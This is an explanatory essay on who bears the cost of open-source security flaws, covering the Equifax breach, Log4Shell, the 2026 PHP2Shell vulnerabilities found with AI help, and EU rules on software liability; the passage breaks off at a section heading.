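Struts belongs to the Apache Software Foundation, a charity that hosts hundreds of open-source projects. According to the foundation's *Responses to Questions from US House Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2017), Nike Zheng reported the flaw to the Struts volunteers on 14 February 2017. The volunteers announced it and released the patch on 7 March.

The foundation announces patches and leaves users to download them. This patch came in a full new release, so a company had to upgrade Struts in each of its applications. The volunteers also described workarounds, and on 20 March they released two plug-ins that removed the flaw without an upgrade.

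GAO's *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the US Congress's auditors, reconstructs the Equifax breach. On 8 March, a government team that warns companies about security threats issued an alert about the Struts flaw. Two days later, unknown people scanned Equifax's systems and found the flaw on the website where consumers dispute errors in their credit reports. They checked that they could run commands there, but took nothing. On 13 May, 67 days after the patch came out, attackers entered through the same website and began looking for data. Equifax noticed them on 29 July.

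Equifax had tried to install the patch. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the company's security team emailed the alert to more than 400 employees and told those responsible for the affected software to patch it within 48 hours. But the mailing list was out of date and didn't include the person responsible for the dispute website, and nobody checked whether the patch had been installed. About a week later, the company scanned its network for vulnerable copies of Struts, but it had configured the scanner incorrectly and missed the copy on the dispute website, which was part of a system dating from the 1980s. The FTC also alleged that Equifax had no accurate list of which systems ran which software.

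Other failures made the theft much larger. GAO found that the attackers obtained unencrypted usernames and passwords, which gave them access to 48 databases unrelated to the website, beyond the three connected with it. They ran about 9,000 searches. Equifax's device for spotting suspicious traffic couldn't inspect encrypted traffic because a digital certificate had expired about ten months before the breach. Signs of an intrusion became visible once an administrator renewed the certificate.

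The Apache Software Foundation blamed the breach on Equifax's failure to install the update. The foundation had an interest in saying so, but the dates support its claim. Republican staff in Congress also concluded that the breach was "entirely preventable", according to the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018).

### What Equifax lost and what everyone else lost

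According to the FTC (2019), the attackers took the names and birth dates of at least 147 million people, 145.5 million Social Security numbers, and the details of 209,000 payment cards. A bank can replace a stolen card in a week, but Americans normally keep the same Social Security number for life, so a thief can still use a stolen number years later to borrow money in its owner's name.

The FTC says that the stolen data came mostly from consumers who had bought something from Equifax, such as a credit score or identity theft protection. ADTmag's *Companies Facing FTC Legal Action Over Log4j Breaches* (2022) points out that most people never volunteered their credit information to the company, which gets much of it from lenders and other businesses. Even the customers were third parties to Struts, because they had no say in whether Equifax used it and couldn't have installed the patch themselves.

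In July 2019 Equifax agreed to pay between $575 million and $700 million to settle with the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and 50 states and territories. It also settled with its investors for $149 million, according to *Equifax Inc*, a page from the investors' lawyers, BLB&G.

| Payment | Amount ($ million) | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer fund | 300, plus up to 125 if claims exceed it | People whose data the attackers took |
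| Payment to states and territories | 175 | Governments |
| Civil penalty | 100 | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau |
| Investors' lawsuit | 149 | People who had bought Equifax securities |

Even at its maximum of $425 million, the consumer fund comes to about $2.90 for each of the 147 million people. Part of it pays for credit monitoring, which warns people of new activity on their credit records. Someone who could document larger losses could claim up to $20,000. Equifax also had to give all US consumers extra free credit reports for seven years.

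The company's own loss was much larger than the consumer fund. Equifax's *2020 Annual Report* (2020) puts its losses from lawsuits and investigations at $800.9 million in 2019, after insurance. Other costs from the breach came to $777.5 million over three years, for a total of almost $1.6 billion. Some of that money bought better computer systems. Equifax lost $399 million in 2019, after making a profit of $300 million the year before.

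Yet Equifax's revenue grew in both 2018 and 2019, and it paid shareholders about $188 million in dividends each year. The US tax authority ended one of its contracts with Equifax, but most customers evidently stayed. Many of them are lenders, who lost little in the breach and still needed credit reports. The people whose data was stolen couldn't easily punish Equifax by leaving, because lenders would keep sending it their records. Without lawsuits and regulators, Equifax might have borne only a small part of the harm.

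The extent of the harm to the public is uncertain. In 2020, US prosecutors charged four members of the Chinese military with the theft. Spies have less reason than ordinary criminals to open credit cards in other people's names, so the financial damage may be smaller than one would expect from the number of victims. But people also lost time and privacy, and some paid for protection they would not otherwise have needed.

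### How Log4Shell worked

Most programs keep a log, a record of events such as logins and errors. Log4j is a popular open-source library for writing logs in Java programs. It can replace certain codes in a message with other information, such as the date. In 2013, its developers added a code that could fetch the replacement from another computer. Log4j processed these codes even when they appeared in text from a stranger, and nobody reported the danger for about eight years.

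To use the flaw, which became known as Log4Shell, an attacker wrote a code containing the address of a server they controlled and put it somewhere the target was likely to log, such as the username box on a login page or a chat message in the game Minecraft. When the target's server logged the text, Log4j found the code and contacted the attacker's server. The reply directed the target to a small program, which the target downloaded and ran. The attacker needed no password, and the machine that ran the program could be deep inside a company's network if the company processed its logs there.

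In November 2021, a researcher reported a flaw in Log4j by email to the small group of volunteers who maintained it, as Ellis and Bollampalli recount in *Bug Bounties and FOSS*. While working on a fix, the volunteers learned that attackers were already using the flaw. It became widely known on 9 December, and the volunteers hurried out a new version. That version fixed only part of the problem, so they released several more before the end of the month, and careful users had to update each time.

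### Users who didn't know they had it

Equifax's security team knew that the company used Struts but couldn't find every copy. Many organisations didn't know that they used Log4j. Ellis and Bollampalli note that there was no master list of the applications that contained it. Google estimated that tens of thousands of software packages contained it.

Suppose a hospital buys a program for booking appointments, and the seller built it with a free web toolkit that uses Log4j. The hospital sees only the seller's name, and the seller may never have looked at what the toolkit contains. Even if the hospital learns about the Log4j flaw from the news, it usually has to wait for the seller to update the program. The volunteers who maintain Log4j can't warn the hospital or the seller directly, because they don't know who uses their code.

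Attacks using Log4Shell, the flaw in Log4j, began before most users could deal with it. *Tragedy of the Digital Commons* (Sharma 2023), a law review article, cites an estimate of ten million attempts an hour in the United States alone. Belgium's defence ministry shut down part of its network after attackers used the flaw, and Quebec closed thousands of government websites. Hackers linked to the Chinese government used Log4Shell in a campaign that broke into the systems of several US states.

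Sharma writes that nearly half of the world's corporate networks were successfully attacked within five days, which seems too high. The headline of the news story she cites refers only to attempted attacks. Attempts take almost no effort, and most of them probably failed. Ellis and Bollampalli conclude that the work of volunteers, companies and governments appears to have prevented the worst outcomes.

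Because of that work, many copies of Log4j stayed unpatched. Sharma reports that 30% of organisations had not begun to look for Log4Shell in their systems, despite the warnings. In July 2022, a US government review board predicted that vulnerable copies would remain in use for many years, perhaps a decade or more. Old versions can also still be downloaded, so a programmer who reuses an old configuration can reintroduce the flaw into a system that someone else has fixed.

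Later data suggest that old software is a bigger problem than this one flaw. In late 2023 Veracode, a software security testing company, examined more than 38,000 applications that used Log4j. Just under 3% still had a version vulnerable to Log4Shell, but about 32% used a much older version that its developers had stopped maintaining in 2015. Log4Shell mostly does not affect that version, which lacks the faulty feature, but it has other serious flaws that the project will not fix. These applications belonged to organisations that pay to have their software checked, so the figures are probably worse elsewhere. Still, the difference between 3% and 32% suggests that alarming news about a flaw gets people to patch at least that flaw.

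### The Federal Trade Commission's warning

On 4 January 2022, less than four weeks after Log4Shell became public, the FTC (2022) warned companies that failing to find and patch it might break the law. It reminded them that Equifax had failed to patch a known vulnerability and had agreed to pay $700 million, though that was the most the settlement could require. The FTC said it would pursue companies that didn't take reasonable steps to protect consumers' data from Log4j "or similar known vulnerabilities in the future".

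The warning mostly relied on a general ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", which Hunton's *FTC Puts Companies on Notice* says the FTC has long used in data security cases. This resembles a negligence rule, since a company that takes reasonable care can escape punishment even if attackers get in. The agency aimed the threat at companies that use Log4j. It described the volunteers who write such software as often short of money and people, and didn't suggest they owed anyone damages.

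This gives a company a reason to patch even when most of the harm would fall on others. However, the FTC's powers have large gaps. GAO explains that the agency can't routinely inspect credit reporting companies for compliance with this ban, so it usually has to wait until something goes wrong. Banks and non-profit organisations are outside its authority under the same law, though banks have their own regulators. The FTC also couldn't seek a civil penalty from Equifax, and the $100 million penalty in the settlement went to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau instead.

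### Does the cost fall on the public?

Sharma argues that companies neglect the security of open-source software because the public bears most of the cost. Her argument starts with companies free riding on the limited number of people who maintain the code. Some companies would contribute if they were sure that enough others would. Others never will, because they expect a company like Google, which has more to lose, to do the work.

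Many of these companies also don't check the code they use or install patches. A breach can be expensive for them, but Sharma thinks it can be far worse for people who depend on a power grid or a water system. Customers often don't know which open-source components are in the products they buy, so they can't press these companies to do better.

Sharma would put the cost on the party that can avoid the harm most cheaply, which she thinks is the company that builds open-source code into a commercial product. That company chooses the component, can test it before selling the product, and can keep a list of which customers received it. A small bakery that buys the finished program can do none of this. Sharma cites an estimate that fixing a vulnerable component while writing a program costs about 1% as much as replacing it after the program is in use, though one of the two companies behind the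 estimate sells tools for finding such components. She compares software to cars, where a manufacturer can be liable for a faulty part that it bought from someone else. The European Union has since adopted a similar approach to products that contain software.

One objection is that careless users lose too. Sharma accepts that companies paid to shut down and repair their systems after Log4Shell, and that some lost customers' trust. Equifax lost $1.6 billion after neglecting a patch, far more than an accurate mailing list and a properly configured scanner would have cost.

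This makes it hard to see the breach as a calculated decision to let the public suffer. Equifax already had a 48-hour rule for patching but failed to make sure that anyone followed it. But companies check what worries their managers, and the settlement gave Equifax's managers more to worry about. Its board must now certify every year that the company is complying with the security requirements. Equifax also created the post of chief information security officer, which reports directly to the chief executive. Equifax (2026) says its security and technology overhaul cost $3 billion. The company might have modernised its 1980s systems anyway, but probably not so fast.

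Data-protection law and lawsuits also made Equifax bear part of the public's loss. The $800.9 million in legal losses comes to about $5.45 for each of the 147 million victims. Equifax paid for all of the harm only if the average victim lost no more than that, in which case the public's loss gave it a strong enough reason to be careful. The average could easily have been higher, since an hour on the phone to a bank is worth $7.25 even at the US federal minimum wage, but many victims probably did nothing and never noticed any effect. A company's incentives are the same whether the money goes to victims or to governments, but the difference matters greatly to victims, and less than half of the $1.6 billion could ever have gone to them.

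Equifax is also an unusually favourable case for the objection. It was a rich company, it found out about the breach, and investigators could trace the stolen records to it. A smaller company may go bankrupt before it can pay, or may never notice that anyone has broken in. Dozens of organisations may hold the same person's Social Security number, so a victim of identity theft often can't show which of them lost it. If victims and regulators catch only one in five careless companies, and each one caught pays exactly for the harm it did, a careless company can expect to pay for only a fifth of the harm it causes.

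The law also recognises some losses better than others. Banks and other financial institutions sued Equifax too, but a court dismissed some of their claims because they hadn't shown the kind of injury that gives someone standing to sue. Data-protection law does little for people who lose a service rather than their data. When Quebec took its websites offline, students and others who needed them had to wait, and there was no data breach for which the province could compensate them. A careless user may also be a public body, and fining it would mostly move taxpayers' money around.

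Sharma is right that part of the cost falls on the public, but the Equifax case shows that the law can shift a large part of it back to the company. It is much less clear that this helps with her other complaint, that companies don't support the people who maintain the code. The Apache Software Foundation told Congress that only a very small percentage of its corporate users donate money or have employees contribute to its projects. It had no record of code from Equifax employees, although it couldn't rule out that some had contributed privately. None of the settlement money went to Struts.

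This didn't matter much for Struts, because the volunteers fixed the flaw three weeks after hearing about it. It may have mattered a great deal for Log4j, because the flaw sat in public code for eight years and a paid reviewer might have found it. Fear of a settlement like Equifax's gives a company good reason to install the next patch quickly, but much less reason to pay someone to look for the next flaw, since every other user, including its competitors, would benefit for free.

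## PHP and the 2026 wave of AI-found flaws

By 2026, AI models had made it easy to look for flaws like Log4Shell. A model can read a large project and list suspected vulnerabilities, and anyone can run it, including people who have never contributed to the project. Somebody then has to work out which of these are real, write patches that don't break anything, and install them. Models help with this work too, but it still takes people a lot of time.

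### More reports than maintainers can read

curl is a widely used open-source tool for transferring data over the internet. Its project used to pay a bounty to people who reported vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, ended the payments for good in January 2026 because of a flood of poor reports written by AI, according to Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*.

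Cheap reports can ruin a bounty. Suppose the bounty is $500 and a report takes $200 worth of work. Someone who cares only about the money will send a report if the chance that it is right is above 200/500, or 40%. If AI cuts the cost of a report to $1, any chance above one in 500 is enough. Each wrong report may take a maintainer an hour to reject, which is an externality because the sender doesn't bear that burden. Ending the bounty removes the financial motive for both bad and good reports.

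In spring 2026 the reports got much better, which created a different problem. Christopher Robinson, chief security architect of OpenSSF, told Poireault that maintainers were now receiving large numbers of reports of real vulnerabilities. He dated the change to the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic offered only to selected organisations, and to similar programmes at OpenAI. Robinson said that even Stenberg now accepted AI as a way of finding flaws. OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine messages a month to about 70.

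Many of the reports are duplicates. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers were using the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws. Finding flaws used to be close to a total-effort job, in which each extra searcher added something. When everyone runs the same model on the same code, later searches add much less than the first, but maintainers still have to read every report.

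PHP is a programming language for building websites. In October, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) reported that the team had published 15 vulnerabilities since 1 July, closed 106 other reports and still had a backlog. The 106 closed reports described something that wasn't a vulnerability, repeated an earlier report or couldn't be reproduced. Daubois, a member of the team, says ruling out a false report takes as long as confirming a real one. The team uses AI to check claims and group similar reports, but a person makes every decision and writes or reviews every patch.

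Someone else can check AI findings before maintainers see them. In November, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) described a pilot in which GitHub and its owner Microsoft started with thousands of unchecked AI findings. After checking them, the companies privately sent only 99 reports to six open-source projects. If "thousands" means only two thousand, that is about one report for every twenty findings. This spared the maintainers the sorting, but they still received an average of more than 16 reports per project, each of which may need a patch.

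### How the PHP flaws came to light

About 70% of websites use PHP. In October 2026 its developers rushed out patches for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell. They had seen the first signs of one of the flaws two years earlier.

In 2024, Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for PHP's first outside security audit in years. CIRCL's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* lists 27 issues and notes that the budget covered only the most critical parts of the code. While fixing one of them, a developer working for the PHP Foundation, a non-profit that funds work on the language, noticed a deeper problem with how PHP handles running out of memory.

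PHP limits how much memory each web request can use. If a request reached the limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker who carefully triggered this could take over the server without logging in, and on one common setup the attack worked before any of the website's own code ran. In the second PHP2Shell flaw, an error at the wrong point could similarly leave PHP using memory that belonged to an earlier request.

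In 2024, nobody knew how to turn the memory problem into an attack. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says that the security team, a mix of volunteers and developers paid by the foundation, came up with several fixes. Each risked breaking existing websites, creating new ways to crash a server, or forcing changes to many add-ons that other people maintained. The team needed consensus but couldn't reach it, and "feared the repercussions of shipping the wrong choice". The few developers who understood this part of PHP were also busy with other work. Work on the fix stalled and restarted for months, which the foundation calls "a structural failure".

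The team's fear was reasonable. If a patch breaks thousands of websites, their owners complain the same day and know whom to blame, whereas nobody complains about a delayed fix for a flaw that looks theoretical unless an attack comes. The people an attack would harm had no part in the discussion, and most didn't know it was happening.

AI helped end the delay. On 30 July 2026 Calif, a security company, began auditing PHP under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme. On 11 August one of its researchers reported a working attack based on the same memory problem. OpenAI independently reported the problem the same day, and on 24 August the security company Wiz reported another way to exploit it. Separate groups were finding the flaw within days of each other, so attackers had a good chance of finding it too.

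Calif needed 12 days to show that the flaw was dangerous. The patch came out 71 days after the report, even though the repair was the top priority for everyone working on security at the foundation. Some of them worked on it full-time, and eventually through weekends. Some of the 71 days went into coordinating with the companies and volunteers who distribute PHP, and OpenAI reported further attacks as late as 18 September. The foundation says several people could not have worked on the problem full-time without its money. Without that money, the wait would probably have been longer.

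### The leak

The PHP team planned to publish the patch on 22 October. It had given distributors the patch early, under an embargo, so that updates would be ready for everyone at the same time. On the afternoon of 20 October, the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that one person who had spread the news hadn't known about the restrictions. The team brought the release forward by a day.

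Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Calif then published a video of its attack by mistake. Calif deleted the video, but copies spread, and the foundation thinks they sped up other people's attempts to build an attack.

Early on 21 October Chainguard, which supplies its customers with ready-patched open-source software, gave them the fix before its official release. The foundation objected that any attacker could study the fix and work out the flaw while every other PHP user was still waiting. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that reports of attacks justified the early release. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that those reports don't hold up. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17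 October, before the leak. This gives Lorenc's argument some support, though it is evidence of an attempt, not of a successful attack. The early release protected Chainguard's customers a few hours sooner but increased the risk to everyone else who used PHP.

The official release came out at 13:40 UTC that day. PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026) says that Daniel Scherzer, whom the foundation had hired in September, published the changes at 6:30 in the morning after four hours' sleep. Many administrators then depended on Ondřej Surý, a volunteer who packages PHP's source code so that a company can install it on thousands of servers at once. EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) reports that he told The Atlantic, "If I was not available, it would take more time."

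### What attackers managed to do

Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release. Japanese banks also went offline, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). InfoQ reports that operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had worked.

The attacks did much less damage than people had feared. Constantin also reports that by 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had succeeded. The following week, attackers broke into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. Sanabria, a security specialist, wrote then that he had seen no evidence of real breaches and that the attack programs posted online didn't seem to work.

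On 28 October, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls and got into a network connected with the US government. If that is right, the earlier statements were out of date within days. But 24 firewalls is very few for software this common, and two days later Whittaker (2026) wrote in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacks.

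Most of the known harm therefore came from the precautions. A bank customer in Japan who lost access to their account was a third party to PHP, and was harmed even though no attacker got in. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. The precautions seem reasonable, because Calif had a working attack and nobody could know on 21 October how long criminals would take to build one. The leak probably caused many of the shutdowns, since a quiet release on the planned date would have let operators update before attackers knew where to look.

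The repair also can't reach every copy of PHP. The patched versions go back only to PHP 8.2, and the project no longer regularly updates anything older. Greig cites a count by the security service VirusTotal of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 (15%) of which showed versions too old for regular updates. Cisco researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable systems may never get a patch. The PHP team published limited fixes for three older versions, but only as source code, which many administrators can't easily use. PHP also runs inside home routers and storage devices whose owners probably don't know it's there.

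Even people who can patch often wait. In a Linux Foundation survey of 308 people who work on security, the most common reason for putting off a fix was the risk of breaking something (28%), followed by lack of time (22%). OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026), a post by the head of a company that helped sponsor the survey, reports these results. More AI-found flaws mean more updates, and each update could break something. An application built from many components can need a series of updates to fix one flaw, because each component that depends on the faulty one may need its own new release.

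Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that the PHP project patched seven more critical flaws in November, including one left by an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell.

### Who pays, and what they get for it

AI companies now provide some of the most useful help. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to Mythos so they can secure their software before attackers have anything as good. PHP's developers used Mythos to scan their code in 2026. They got access mostly through contacts at Alpha-Omega, a grant-maker linked to OpenSSF. A small project without such contacts may not know whom to ask. OpenAI gave the PHP team access to Daybreak Red, a restricted model for security research, as part of its support for open-source maintainers.

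These companies have good commercial reasons to help. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports that OpenAI called the flaw "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory" and said that advanced AI had found it before attackers did. Helping to protect much of the web is very good publicity for a company that sells AI. The companies also want to protect their reputations, since people will blame them if criminals use their models to break into websites. These motives don't make the help less useful to PHP, but finding a dramatic flaw brings better publicity than spending ten weeks on a patch that nobody notices. A company that wants publicity will therefore tend to spend too much on finding flaws and too little on fixing them.

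Google has funded some repairs. Its AI agent, CodeMender, contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025, according to *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026). AI models can also help write mathematical proofs that a program is free of certain kinds of flaws.

A proof of this kind shows that a program has a certain property for every input it covers, whereas a test tries only some of them. It might show, for example, that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Experts need a lot of time to write such a proof by hand. Because a computer checks each step, a maintainer doesn't have to trust the model or read the whole argument. But someone must still decide which properties are worth proving, and a change to the code may require a new proof. A proof about memory errors also wouldn't rule out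 a flaw like Log4Shell, where the program did what its developers had written it to do.

Companies that depend on open-source code have also organised. Poireault counts five large efforts that began within about two months of each other in 2026:

| Effort | Who started it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | May |
| Athena | Chainguard | Mid-June |
| Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance | The Linux Foundation's group for the financial sector | June |
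| Akrites | Linux Foundation | End of June |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | NVIDIA | July |

Lightwell has $5 billion behind it, almost a thousand times what the Core Infrastructure Initiative had raised by May 2014. It is meant to serve the business customers of Red Hat, an IBM company that sells support for open-source software. This avoids free riding much as OpenSSL's support contracts did. Other users benefit when Red Hat's fixes go back into the public code, but a project that none of Red Hat's customers uses may get nothing. Banks have a similar motive to pay a company for fixes. Some told Chainguard that AI had helped them find vulnerabilities "they are not equipped to fix".

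The money still reaches projects very unevenly. Zorz reports that in 2024 the Linux Foundation brought in $292 million and the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts Struts and Log4j, brought in $2.4 million. The Linux Foundation does much besides security, so these figures don't measure how well either foundation protects its code, but they show how little money can support software that large companies use.

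Volunteers spend their own time on work that others avoid. People who send AI-written reports leave the checking to Daubois and his colleagues, and companies that install Surý's packages don't have to build PHP themselves or pay someone else to. Surý may well be happy to do it, since he has packaged PHP for many years, but his willingness doesn't give those companies a plan for when he is ill or wants to stop.

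### The case for public money

*The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026), published two days after the PHP release, called the incident "the perfect example" of why open-source projects need more money and people. Quintin, who works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants corporations to contribute both. He describes PHP as the work of a few volunteers in their free time, but the PHP Foundation says a small group of developers it funds now does most of the security work. The foundation has asked governments, hosting companies and other businesses that rely on PHP to help pay.

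Governments have good reason to contribute. They run PHP on their own websites, so they are free riders too when they don't pay. They also answer to the people who suffer when a bank or a public service goes offline, most of whom will never sponsor a programming language. Neither a single company nor a coalition of companies has reason to count those people's losses. The 2024 audit is an encouraging precedent, because a government agency paid for it when there was no emergency, and it led a developer to the flaw two years before the crisis.

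But the audit also shows how public money can fail. The money paid for finding problems, but the most important one then went unfixed for two years. More developers would have helped, but they might still have argued over which fix to choose. The PHP team has since begun to allow decisions by majority vote, which costs almost nothing. Studies of whether funding improves security are inconclusive, so a government that funded this work would be relying largely on the plausible view that people do more of it when they are paid.

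Another objection is that money given after a crisis tends to disappear once people stop worrying. The money that companies pooled after Heartbleed did run out. The efforts of 2026 also came in a rush, after Mythos frightened people. Those that sell a service may last as long as they have customers, but grants and free access to models depend on donors staying interested. Gold Eagle, the US government's new programme for coordinating vulnerability reports, relies on "existing authorities and resources", so it may not bring much new money.

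The objection is a reason to fund salaries for many years, and to commit the money while people are still paying attention. Without that commitment, a project may train someone and then lose them. In May 2026, the PHP Foundation (2026) announced a grant from Alpha-Omega for a new security team. According to Laravel News' *The PHP Foundation Launches an Ecosystem Security Team*, the job of leading the team was full-time but lasted only six months. If the job began when the foundation announced it, it ended in November, when PHP had to patch seven more critical flaws.

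## European law: the company that sells the product pays

After Log4Shell, Sharma argued that companies that build open-source code into commercial products should bear the cost of the code's flaws. The European Union largely adopted this idea in two 2024 laws. The Cyber Resilience Act requires companies that sell software or connected devices to keep them secure, and the new Product Liability Directive makes companies compensate people injured by their defective products. A third law, the AI Act, regulates AI models, including those that developers give away.

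| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act duties to report attacks |
| 9 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive, for products placed on the market from then on |
| 11 December 2027 | Main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act |

The EU sometimes postpones its technology laws. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted changes to the AI Act that mainly delayed its requirements, according to Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). Those changes chiefly concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and do not change the start date in the table. The Cyber Resilience Act's dates were also unchanged when the law firm Orrick summarised the European Commission's latest guidance in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

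### Who counts as a manufacturer

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024) defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. The product can be free, as long as the manufacturer supplies it as part of a commercial activity. Charging a price is the clearest case, but a company also acts commercially if it gives software away to make money from another service.

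The Act covers only products that users install or run themselves. It mostly excludes software that stays on a provider's servers, unless a product needs that software to work, as when a phone app unlocks a door through the maker's server. The Act wouldn't have covered the Equifax website that attackers broke into in 2017, because Equifax used Apache Struts to run its own service and didn't sell anyone a copy. Other EU laws, on data protection and essential services, deal with careless operators.

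From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer may not put a product on the market with a known vulnerability that attackers could exploit. It must ship the product with secure default settings, test it regularly and provide free security updates. It must normally keep fixing vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for as long as people are likely to use the product if that is shorter. The maximum fine for breaking the main rules is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

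These duties extend to free code inside the product. Before using a library, the manufacturer has to take reasonable steps to make sure the library won't endanger the product, such as checking whether it gets regular updates, looking it up in a public database of vulnerabilities, or testing it. If the manufacturer later finds a flaw in the library, it must tell the maintainer, fix its own product, and give the maintainer any patch it writes. A company can therefore no longer free ride by fixing its own copy without telling the maintainer.

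Manufacturers must also keep a list of the components in their software, but it only has to include "top-level dependencies", the components that the manufacturer added directly. This minimum may not prevent a repeat of the confusion over Log4j, when many organisations didn't know that they used it. If a seller of booking software uses a web toolkit that in turn uses Log4j, the list could name the toolkit and leave out Log4j. The seller also doesn't have to show the list to its customers. But it must deal with vulnerabilities in every component, so a sensible seller will keep a longer list than the law requires.

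Products on the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from the main duties unless someone substantially modifies them after that date. Many old routers and storage devices that run PHP will therefore stay as they are.

### Reporting attacks within a day

Manufacturers have had to report attacks since 11 September 2026, including attacks on products they sold before then. The duty begins when a manufacturer learns that someone has exploited a vulnerability in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. According to the European Commission's page *Cyber Resilience Act*, the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited vulnerability, it must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.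 The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the problem and how they can protect themselves.

A central store of unpatched flaws would be very valuable to a spy or a thief, and the leak of the PHP flaws in October shows how easily such information gets out. But the duty covers only flaws that at least one attacker already knows, and the national team can delay passing on a report if spreading it would be dangerous. These limits make the risk much smaller than if manufacturers had to report every flaw they found, but they don't remove it.

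The reporting system is still rather clumsy. In *Cyber Resilience Act*, an assessment for free-software developers, Fermigier (2026) notes that the platform opened with no way to submit reports automatically. Someone has to fill in about twenty fields by hand for each report and can't attach a file. He adds that a manufacturer need not report a flaw in a library if its product can never reach the faulty code. That saves paperwork, but checking this may take more than 24 hours.

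### Volunteers and stewards

The Act places no duties on a person who contributes code to someone else's open-source project, or on a volunteer who runs a project and makes no money from it. Companies may pay for the project's development or send it code without turning it into a commercial product.

The boundary is less clear for maintainers who earn some money. The Act's preamble lists donations above a project's costs as a possible sign of commercial activity. The Commission's July 2026 guidance is more lenient. Orrick reports that, under this guidance, a donation link doesn't show an intention to profit, even if donations exceed costs, unless people in effect have to donate to get the software. Optional paid support doesn't make the free software commercial either. This should reassure projects like OpenSSL, which is funded mainly by support contracts. But OpenSSL also sells fixes for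 old versions, and under the same guidance, code shared only with paying customers isn't open source. A project that sells such code may well count as its manufacturer under the Act.

The Act creates a new category for organisations that support free software without selling it. An open-source steward is a legal entity, such as a foundation or company, that gives sustained support to particular open-source products meant for commercial use and keeps them viable. The Apache Software Foundation seems to fit this description. A steward must:

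- adopt and document a security policy that covers how developers handle vulnerabilities
- cooperate with the authorities that enforce the Act
- report exploited vulnerabilities if it takes part in developing the software, and severe incidents on the systems it provides for developers.

Under the regulation's wording, the steward duties begin in December 2027, because only the manufacturers' reporting duties started early. Authorities can't fine a steward for breaking these rules. This makes the duties hard to enforce, but a fine would take money from an organisation that gives its software away and may already have too little to spend on security.

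The rules for stewards are unclear in other ways too. heise's *Cyber Resilience Act* reports that an open-source working group wrote a white paper to work out what stewards are supposed to do. Fermigier found that the English text of the law bars a manufacturer of one product from being the steward of another, while the French text only bars a company from being both for the same product. Both texts have equal legal force. The Commission's guidance lets a company be the manufacturer of its paid edition and the steward of its free edition, which neither text clearly allows. The guidance isn't binding, so a court could disagree with it.

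### When software injures someone

The Cyber Resilience Act sets rules for how companies must prevent harm. If they fail to prevent it, the Product Liability Directive determines who pays. The directive replaces a law from 1985, and EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Products placed on the market before that date stay under the old rules.

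The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) imposes strict liability. An injured person must prove only that the product was defective, that they suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider safety-related cybersecurity rules, so a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act can help a victim win.

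Under the directive, software counts as a product whether it comes on a device, as a download or as a cloud service. The directive treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Source code alone isn't a product, because it counts as information.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its author develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart* (2024) notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial. If a company builds exempt software into something it sells, the company, not the author, is liable for defects in that software.

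The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of private data. It doesn't cover a leak of personal data or a purely financial loss. Most victims of the Equifax breach would therefore get nothing under it, though EU data-protection law gives people a separate right to compensation for leaks.

### From a volunteer's library to a fire

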